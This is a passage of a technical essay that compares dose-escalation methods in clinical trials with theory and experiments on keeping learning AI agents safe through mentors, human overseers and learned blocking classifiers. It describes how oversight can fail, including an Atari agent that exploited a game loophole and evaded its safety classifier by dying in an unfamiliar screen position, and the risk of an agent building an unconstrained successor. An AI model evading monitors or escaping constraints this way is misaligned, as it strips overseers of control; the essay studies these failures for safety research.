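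Investigators also cannot rank all the dose combinations beforehand. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers three doses of drug A and two of drug B. Raising the dose of either drug increases the risk if the other dose stays the same. But it is unclear whether a low dose of A with a high dose of B is riskier than a medium dose of A with a low dose of B. The six combinations have five possible orders. Two drugs with four doses each have 24,024. For three drugs with two, three and four doses, Chen and colleagues report that a laptop ran out of memory after listing about two million orders.

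The partial-order CRM works with a short list of possible orders. After each patient or cohort, it fits a CRM curve under every order on the list and uses the order with the highest posterior probability to choose the next combination. Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable initial guesses, such a trial eventually finds the right combination if and only if at least one order on the list places all the safer combinations before it and all the riskier ones after it. Mistakes within the safer group or within the riskier group do not stop the trial from eventually finding the right combination, which supports the view that the CRM can tolerate errors away from the MTD.

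A list of orders that fails the condition can make a trial much less likely to choose the right combination. In simulated trials of 12 combinations with 60 patients, four well-chosen orders led to the right choice 54% of the time on average, compared with 45% for four badly chosen ones. In the three cases where none of the badly chosen orders met the condition, they led to the right choice only 26%, 18% and 14% of the time, compared with 48%, 38% and 45% for the well-chosen orders.

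Switching from one order to another can also make the estimates jump in the wrong direction. In an example from Kovačević and colleagues, a patient had no DLT on a low dose of A with a high dose of B, yet the estimated risk of a medium dose of A with the same dose of B rose from 49% to 56%. Several orders had almost the same posterior probability, and the new result changed which one was slightly more probable than the rest. Kovačević and colleagues recommend averaging over all the listed orders, weighted by their probabilities. When they reran a real trial of neratinib and temsirolimus with partly simulated patients, averaging removed these reversals and roughly halved the largest jumps. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) proposes a partial-order design for an actual cancer trial but describes the uptake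 of such methods as slow.

Permissions for agents resemble drug combinations more than single drugs. An agent can leak confidential files by email only if it can both read the files and send emails, so a clean record with each permission alone is no evidence about how safe the agent is with both.

The number of possible orders grows just as fast. Three on/off permissions correspond to three drugs with two doses each, which have 48 possible orders. Even the assumption that each extra permission adds risk can be wrong, because an agent allowed to delete files becomes safer if it is also allowed to make backups.

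If each class of command needs 59 clean approvals, Taneja and Weber's rule requires 1,180 approvals to clear the 20 classes that can ever run unattended. Clearing each of the 190 pairs of those classes separately would take 11,210. One task can involve several pairs, so the real number would be lower, but some harms need three or more steps. Plaut and colleagues' theory of agents with mentors assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and it does not require ranking actions by risk.

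### When a higher dose does no more good

The highest tolerable dose is not always the best one, because the benefit of some targeted drugs levels off while toxicity is still low. Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov (2026) write in *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* that the same can happen with immunotherapies, and that benefit can even fall at higher doses while side effects continue to increase. Manski cites modelling studies suggesting that doses in some large immunotherapy trials could be cut by at least half without losing any benefit.

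An overdose limit still works in this situation, because harm still rises with the dose. The mistake is to keep raising the dose until it reaches the limit. The FDA's Project Optimus encourages companies to weigh benefit, safety and drug levels in the body instead of toxicity alone. The agency published draft guidance on choosing doses of cancer drugs in 2023 and a final version in 2024. Manski criticised the draft for defining the best dose as one that might achieve the desired effect "while minimizing toxicity". If benefit and harm both rise with the dose, no dose can maximise one and minimise the other, so somebody has to decide how much harm to accept for a given benefit.

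Some designs put that decision into a formula. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, use a score that other statisticians developed:

U = 1 − [(t/τ_T)^k + ((1−e)/(1−τ_E))^k]^(1/k)

Here t is the probability of toxicity and e is the probability that the treatment works. The highest acceptable toxicity is τ_T, the lowest acceptable effectiveness is τ_E, and k reflects how investigators trade toxicity against effectiveness. A treatment that always works and is never toxic scores 1, and one that always works but has the highest acceptable toxicity scores 0.

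Suppose the toxicity limit τ_T is 0.35, τ_E is 0.20 and k is 2. A dose that works in 45% of patients and harms 10% scores about 0.26. A higher dose that works in 50% and harms 28% scores about −0.02. Both doses are within the limit, so a trial designed to find the MTD would select the higher dose, while a trial designed to find the optimal biological dose, the one with the best balance of benefit and harm, would select the lower dose.

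More permission may not make an agent more useful. If an agent can fix a program in a test copy and hand over the result, access to the live system adds risk with little benefit. The operator would then look for the lowest permission level at which the agent can do its work, and could stop there even if higher levels were within the risk limit.

### Patients who differ

One dose-toxicity curve may not fit everyone in a trial. O'Quigley and Conaway note that children with acute leukaemia tolerate higher doses for their weight than adults do, and that patients who have already had a lot of treatment are more likely to have side effects. Suppose half the patients have a 10% chance of a DLT at some dose and the other half have a 50% chance. The overall rate is 30%, a common target, but the dose is too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

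Investigators could run a separate trial for each group, but each trial would have fewer patients and would not use what the groups have in common. O'Quigley and Conaway suggest comparing two models within one trial. In the first, both groups react the same way to a given dose, while in the second, patients in the more sensitive group react as if they had received the next higher dose.

Chien and colleagues go further with SAFE-T, an algorithm that gives each group its own flexible curves for toxicity and benefit and shares data between the groups. The curves don't have to rise with the dose, although the algorithm still tries new doses one level at a time. It allows a dose only if even a pessimistic estimate of its toxicity is below the limit. Suppose investigators accept a 5% chance that anyone in a 51-patient trial receives an unsafe dose, and they give the first three patients a dose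 already known to be safe. SAFE-T divides the 5% among the other 48 patients, so each patient's dose can have only about a 0.1% probability of being unsafe, compared with EWOC's usual 25%.

SAFE-T's guarantee covers the whole trial, whereas EWOC's covers only the next patient. But the theorem behind SAFE-T's guarantee assumes that the true toxicity curves are drawn from the model's own prior, that an approximation in the calculation is accurate, and that the trial does not stop early.

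Chien and colleagues tested SAFE-T on 18 imaginary drugs whose curves did not come from that prior. It gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best alternative, for 16 of them. For a drug that was more toxic to one group, 3+3 and the CRM, which aren't designed to take account of groups, gave that group many more unsafe doses than the other, while SAFE-T kept the rate low for both. A version of SAFE-T that could choose any dose within a range did less well. For two of four imaginary drugs, it gave unsafe doses to between 21% and 26% of patients in at least one group.

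Sharing results between groups can also make dose selection less accurate. Cao and colleagues' design selects the optimal biological dose for each of several groups at once, sharing more information between groups that appear similar. In simulations with four groups, it usually chose the right doses more often than separate analyses did. But in a few cases where some groups needed low doses and others high ones, sharing made no difference or made selection less accurate, apparently by pulling the chosen doses towards the middle.

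An agent's tasks can differ as much as patients do. If an agent fails on 1% of the invoices it handles, the failures may be spread evenly, or they may all involve foreign currencies, with the agent failing on 20% of those invoices, which make up 5% of the total. Separate records for each kind of invoice would show which is true, but only if someone thinks to separate them. SAFE-T has the same limitation, because investigators have to name the groups before the trial begins.

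## Agents that ask a mentor: what the theorems guarantee

Every trial design described so far begins with a dose that investigators have some reason to think is safe. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has no such starting point, and if it can learn only by acting, no algorithm can make it safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of the agent's two possible actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

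*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with numbers. In one environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it chooses action b, and 0 from then on. In a second environment, the roles of a and b are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, any rule for choosing the first action has at least a 50% chance of losing all future reward in one of the two. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two environments.

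Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes can be undone, or sometimes by judging an agent only on what it could still achieve from its current state. An agent in Hell does well by that second standard, since no action there is better than any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good guarantees across a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they meet.

An agent with a mentor can find out which action is safe by asking one question. If it always asks, it is as safe as the mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. The theorems therefore have to show both that the agent does about as well as the mentor and that the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

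### Asking until the possibilities agree

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must never enter a trap, so any action it might take is safe. It must also have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps before picking again. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.) Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis still on its list implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the mentor act instead. In the example with two environments, neither a nor b passes this check, so the mentor takes the first step. If the mentor chooses a, this rules out the second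 hypothesis and the agent never needs to ask again.

Real evidence is rarely clear enough to rule out a wrong hypothesis completely. Such a hypothesis could keep a tiny posterior probability indefinitely, and the agent would keep asking because of it. Kosoy's agent therefore drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off, η, but this could remove the true one. If all N hypotheses start out equally probable, the average chance of this over the whole run is at most N × η, which is 1% for 20 hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.0005.

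Kosoy proves that, with a suitable cut-off, if the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of questions it asks grows no faster than H^(1/4). The agent can eventually do much better than a mentor who is safe but seldom takes the best action. But the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, and its bounds grow faster than the number of hypotheses.

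### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the short list with an infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow an action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights as results come in. The true environment, μ, must be one of the models and have a prior weight w(μ) above zero.

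At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share, β. It then looks for the policy that does best in the worst of these models. Suppose there are only three models and two plans:

| World-model | Posterior probability | Reward from the routine plan | Reward from the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
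| B | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

On average, the new plan is better. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only A and B. The worst case is 0.7 for the routine plan and 0.8 for the new one, so the agent chooses the new plan. With β at 0.98, it must also consider C, and the new plan's worst case drops to 0. The agent then chooses the routine plan, although C has only a 3% chance of being true.

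An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it relies on a mentor to show it better ways of acting. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the step. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero, but they don't say how fast.

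Their safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history of actions and observations, within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The mentor may still cause E. The bound comes from a world-model μ_E that matches the true environment μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can change this ratio. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or hands over to the mentor if it has no other.

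The agent can therefore cause E only if μ_E drops out of the set, which requires the posterior probability of μ_E to fall to 1 − β or lower. Misleading data can reduce the probability of a true model, but the chance that that probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

Suppose w(μ) is 10⁻³ and c_E is 10⁻². The prior weight of μ_E is then 10⁻⁵. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, the designers must keep μ_E in the set unless its probability falls a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷. This requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁷, so β is 0.9999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

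Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start. The posterior at the end of that period would become the new prior, and w(μ) could then be quite large. If w(μ) were close to 1, setting 1 − β to 10⁻⁴ would be enough in this example. More mentoring would not relax the requirement further, because c_E cannot change until E happens.

The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. The proof also implies that one value of β protects against many events at once. In the example, the 1% is the chance that the agent is the first to cause any event whose c_E is 10⁻² or more, because the same fall in the probability of μ would be the cause each time. But the designers can't calculate c_E for a catastrophe that nobody can describe, so they can't know whether their β is high enough.

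An agent with a high β can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But if β is close enough to 1, the agent very probably won't take an action that the mentor would never take.

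An agent could also learn to imitate the mentor and receive a penalty for straying from the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds that this penalty constrains the agent less if the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one, because the agent can exploit odd actions that the imitator isn't confident enough to rule out. The agent then avoids only actions it knows the mentor would never take, whereas with a pessimistic imitator it also avoids actions the mentor might never take.

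### How β differs from the feasibility bound in a trial

Both β and EWOC's feasibility bound, α, determine how much of a posterior a method may ignore. EWOC ignores the lowest values of the MTD, with total probability α. The pessimistic agent ignores the least probable world-models, with total probability below 1 − β.

α limits the risk only for the next patient, and only on average over the drugs that the prior considers possible. Theorem 11 limits the risk over the agent's whole lifetime, in the one environment the agent is actually in. That is why w(μ) appears in the formula: the less probable the true environment seemed at the start, the more pessimistic the agent has to be.

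A dose-escalation trial could not be this cautious. If the 5-fluorouracil trial had set α at 10⁻⁷, the second patient would have received 140.00003 mg/m² instead of 211, and the dose would hardly ever have risen. The pessimistic agent can be this cautious because the mentor takes new steps on its behalf. A trial has no such mentor, because no doctor already knows the MTD of a new drug and can demonstrate how to reach it.

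### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result from a simpler agent. The real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less.

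Suppose the best plan would normally earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step, but there is a posterior probability p that it leads to −L forever. Its value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) × p

This reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, the mentor takes over once the risk reaches 0.2%. With L at 7, the limit would be 25%, the same as EWOC's usual feasibility bound. In both methods, the size of the possible loss relative to the possible gain determines how much risk to accept at the next step.

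The lifetime guarantee comes from the prior, which covers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs predict disaster as soon as a particular event happens for the first time, and if the event is simple, they have a fair amount of weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if

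L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. Unlike Theorem 11, this guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on w(μ). But L has to double for every extra bit in the description of E, and the limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L. Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe could mean about a thousand times as many handovers.

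Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. With this schedule, total regret against the best of several mentors grows slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate and allowed for only one mentor.

The agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it will also avoid a good result that has a simple description but that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

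### Learning from similar situations

Bayesian agents need a prior over entire environments. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues replace it with a measure of similarity. Their agent treats each situation as a point with n coordinates and assumes what they call local generalisation: an action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′. Compared with what the mentor would do in x itself, this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

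G × (distance between x and x′)

where G is a constant. For example, the 2025 paper says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, if they are alike in other ways.

This assumption alone is not enough. Theorem 4.1 in the 2024 paper shows that if an agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides a line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle, as steeply as local generalisation allows. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

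Suppose there are 10,000 sections, G is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. Even if every question is about a different section, the agent has to guess in the other 9,000, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. The risk on those steps averages 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about e^(−11.25), or 0.001%.

The mentor in this example follows a rule with thousands of unrelated exceptions. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "approve any payment below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves the larger of two payments and refuses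 the smaller. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose every situation, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm combines a learned policy with a check for unfamiliar situations:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to pick one, which proposes an action.
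- On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
- On the other steps, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked about an unfamiliar input, took the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, or there is none, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

Learning the policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The total extra risk of catastrophe is at most the product of these two limits. As the planned number of steps, T, increases, the algorithm uses a stricter check, and this product approaches zero.

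The table shows the rates without constants or logarithms. The 2025 paper uses a slightly different algorithm that asks fewer questions, but its extra risk shrinks a little more slowly.

| Coordinates n | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | T^(9/10) | T^(−1/6) | T^(5/6) |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(41/42) | T^(−1/22) | T^(21/22) |

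With one coordinate, the agent soon needs much less help, but with ten, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. Even under the 2025 rates, a run with ten coordinates would have to be about four million times longer to halve the share of steps on which the agent asks. This is because the agent may have to ask about every region of the space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

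### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

The 2024 paper simplifies the problem in two ways. It counts only catastrophes, so an agent gets no credit for being useful. It also compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, even if the mentor would never have ended up in them. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent ends up in Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, the whole difference in reward counts as regret.

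Plaut and colleagues prove their result by three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The reductions start with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the mentor's action at every step. In the first reduction, the algorithm asks the mentor at only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learns from those. The bound on its mistakes becomes T/k times the bound for a run of k steps.

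The second reduction adds the familiarity check, which turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the risk of catastrophe.

The third leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the bound on the risk of catastrophe holds for every possible set of payoffs. Some of these sets represent the chance of moving into worse situations than the mentor would have reached, so an agent that does well on all of them must stay close to the mentor's path. Its total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on extra risk. Since that bound shrinks to zero, the average loss per step does too.

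Both total regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or T^(3/4) for one coordinate. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Kosoy's agent works with a finite number of states, so given enough time it could ask about every one. But it can learn to act optimally, while Plaut and colleagues' agent is guaranteed only to come close to the mentor's performance.

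### How good the mentor has to be

All these agents inherit the mentor's faults. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run, the 2024 theorem guarantees the agent only about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. For the two agents that avoid unprecedented events, the theorems also don't guarantee that the agent will avoid an event once a mentor has caused it.

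One advantage of a mentor over a reviewer is that a mentor only needs to know one safe action, while a reviewer has to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter argue that people may fail to notice that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. But the theorems don't cover agents that propose an action and ask a person to approve it, which is how most working agents operate. To rely on the theorems, an operator would need someone who chooses the action whenever the agent asks.

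Even a careful person may act unsafely when taking over from an agent because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, each mentor inherits the consequences of what others have already done. For instance, an engineer who would never otherwise damage a database might do so when asked to finish a migration that an agent has left half done.

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies human experts who have a backlog of questions and answer after a delay, so whether it is worth asking depends partly on the backlog's length. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the rule that the algorithm must follow the expert's answer. The algorithm learns to correct the answers as it goes, which would help if an expert tends to make the same kind of error. Both papers prove bounds on ordinary regret, but these bounds don't rule out a single irreparable mistake.

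Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor because providing one for every AI system may be impractical. At each step, their agent either acts or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows one situation in which acting is beneficial, and it assumes that the reward for acting changes gradually with distance from that situation. A dose-escalation trial is in a similar position, with a starting dose that is probably safe and no one to ask about higher doses.

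Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can do well, because the agent learns nothing when it abstains. Their algorithm acts only within a limited distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever its results prove that acting is harmful. It therefore learns partly by doing a limited amount of harm, as a dose-escalation trial does.

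### Known policies, measurable similarity and computation

The similarity-based algorithms require designers to supply a class of policies that includes the mentor's own. This is easy if the mentor applies a payment limit. But if the mentor is an experienced administrator who handles whatever comes up, a class certain to include their policy would be enormous, and the bounds get worse as the class's VC dimension increases.

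The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. It is hard because, for example, two deletion commands can differ by a single character even though one clears a temporary folder and the other erases the disk. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place the two commands far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But if the measured distance is too small, the agent won't ask about the more dangerous command. A single-drug trial avoids this difficulty because the difference between two doses is a number of milligrams.

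Computation is a problem for all of these agents except the simplest. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple sets of world-models, and Ebtekar and Cohen's is not computable. The 2024 algorithm has to replace its class of policies with a finite sample and keep a weight for each policy in it. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and an accuracy of 1%, the theorem behind this step gives an upper bound of about 10³⁶ policies in the sample.

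A developer would therefore have to use an approximation, most likely a neural network trained to predict what happens next. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how much of the theory still holds for such approximations. Even if the network's predictions are close to those of the ideal Bayesian agent on average over the training data, its errors may be large for environments that the prior treats as rare, or for actions that the training data seldom include. An agent that looks for the highest predicted reward will tend to choose actions whose reward the network overestimates.

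Suwandi proves that, in some environments, the network's small average error can grow by a factor of roughly

κ × 2^(K(μ))

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment, and κ measures how much more often certain actions appear in the agent's behavior than in the training data. Even for a 20-bit description, the second factor is about a million.

Some of the ideal agent's protection carries over to an approximate agent. If the approximation error is small enough in the situation at hand, designers can set a more cautious threshold for handing over to the mentor, so that the approximate agent asks whenever the ideal one would. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which the two agents agree about when to ask yet don't avoid the same events. Asking at the right moments is not enough, because the approximate agent still relies on its own flawed predictions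 whenever it doesn't ask.

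## Human overseers who block or approve actions

An agent that asks a mentor has to recognise when it needs help, whereas a person who watches every action can step in even when the agent has no reason to ask. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of oversight on agents learning to play Atari games. Because nobody can watch an agent for millions of steps, they also trained software to take the person's place after a few hours.

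### A person who blocks, then a classifier

At each step, the agent proposes an action and the overseer looks at the current state of the game. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. Saunders and colleagues let the overseer decide which actions are catastrophic, that is, unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

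The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers then train a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe they can test for, even if it also blocks some safe actions. The Blocker then permanently replaces the overseer.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one for each game.

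| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the games slowed down so that they could react, and the Blocker oversaw the next 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but that still leaves about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

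The researchers chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. The overseers therefore only needed to recognize when a catastrophe was about to happen, not to be skilled at the games.

### Why penalties alone failed

Letting the agent cause catastrophes and penalising it heavily for each one would need less human labour. Saunders and colleagues tried this with agents that a human had overseen at first. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

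Such an agent has to cause some catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them, and it can then forget what it learned. Once a Pong agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training can overwrite the lesson. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

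Random exploration could also have caused the repeated catastrophes, so the researchers counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action while the Blocker was in place.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. Further training can undo an agent's good behaviour, so an operator should be cautious about ending supervision because of a good record if the agent is still training.

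### When the classifier meets something new

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent was exploiting a loophole in the game, dying at the right moment to repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked different from its training examples.

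The agent tried random variations and repeated whatever scored well, which amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes even though the agent had no plan to deceive it. The overseers had also made some mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

In Pong, the Blocker stopped even an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A catastrophe in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, so the agent had few ways to make it look unfamiliar. For more complicated games, Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough examples would take too much human time. They suggested calling the overseer back whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, much as the agents do in Plaut and colleagues' theory.

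Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to get more out of the same human effort in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their agent first learned to predict how its surroundings respond to actions, and used the predictions to plan. A human blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a classifier took over. In a small simulated world where the agent had to stay out of the water, it fell in 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for a standard agent with its own classifier. The planning agent's classifier had caught every dangerous move in the test data, but that didn't guarantee it would catch every dangerous move the agent tried later.

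### Robots that learn from takeovers

Later researchers have used interventions mainly to teach the agent its task. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without reward. A person with a joystick takes over whenever the robot is about to do something wrong. The algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then passes these values back to the steps that led to the intervention. It also trains the robot to copy the person's actions.

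The delivery robot trained for 2,000 steps, which took about seven minutes of supervision and at most 15 minutes in total. In 20 trials of each task, it avoided fixed obstacles 17 times and walking people 18 times, and it stopped for a person who suddenly appeared all 20 times. A robot that had only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded 10, 9 and 12 times on the same tasks. Robots probably learn more from takeovers because these happen in the situations the robot gets into, including ones a good driver rarely reaches, such as facing a wall.

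The method produces a capable robot quickly, but 20 trials provide little information about rare accidents. A robot that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20. Unlike the Atari agents, these robots also have no classifier monitoring them after training.

Software can now do most of the intervening as well. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, taught a robot arm five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduler decides what controls the arm at any moment:

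- the policy that the robot is learning
- a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration
- a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects.

The scheduler learns from experience which of these is most likely to succeed. It incurs a small penalty each time it uses one of the two helpers.

The system reserves periods in which the robot works unassisted, because relying too much on the helpers would hide how good the robot had become. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the next unassisted period is longer. If the robot strays too far or a person has to step in for safety, the next period is shorter. This closely resembles a rule-based dose-escalation design such as 3+3, with the length of the unassisted period as the dose.

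A human controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under an earlier method that relied on a human operator and 14.29% under the best automated alternative. The trained robot succeeded in 89.67% of trials, six percentage points more than the best earlier method. On one task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate went from zero to 88%.

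But the 0.77% counts only the steps on which a person was moving the arm. Somebody still had to be ready to take over, mostly early in training, when the robot was most likely to do something unsafe. The robot had help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two automated helpers. Without the planning program, the robot failed completely on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tested this. The system reduces routine corrections by a person, but the results do not show that a robot can learn safely with nobody present.

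### Who approves a dose increase

All these methods treat the overseer's decisions as correct. In a dose-escalation trial, the safety review committee meets before anyone receives a new dose. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* describes how statisticians update their model with all available data and send the committee a report before the meeting. The committee considers the model's results along with side effects and the amount of drug in patients' blood.

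The committee also has time to wait for evidence. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* describes a trial of molnupiravir, an antiviral drug, in which the committee met after the last participant in each cohort had completed seven days of follow-up. In *An Open Label, Adaptive, Phase 1 Trial of High‐Dose Oral Nitazoxanide*, the committee had at least ten days of data on every participant.

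*The DNA-PK inhibitor AZD7648 alone or combined with pegylated liposomal doxorubicin* reports on a first-in-human cancer trial that could begin with one patient per dose. The dose could rise after that patient only if the committee recommended it and the patient had no drug-related side effect of grade 2 (moderate) or higher. Otherwise, that cohort and all later ones needed at least three patients.

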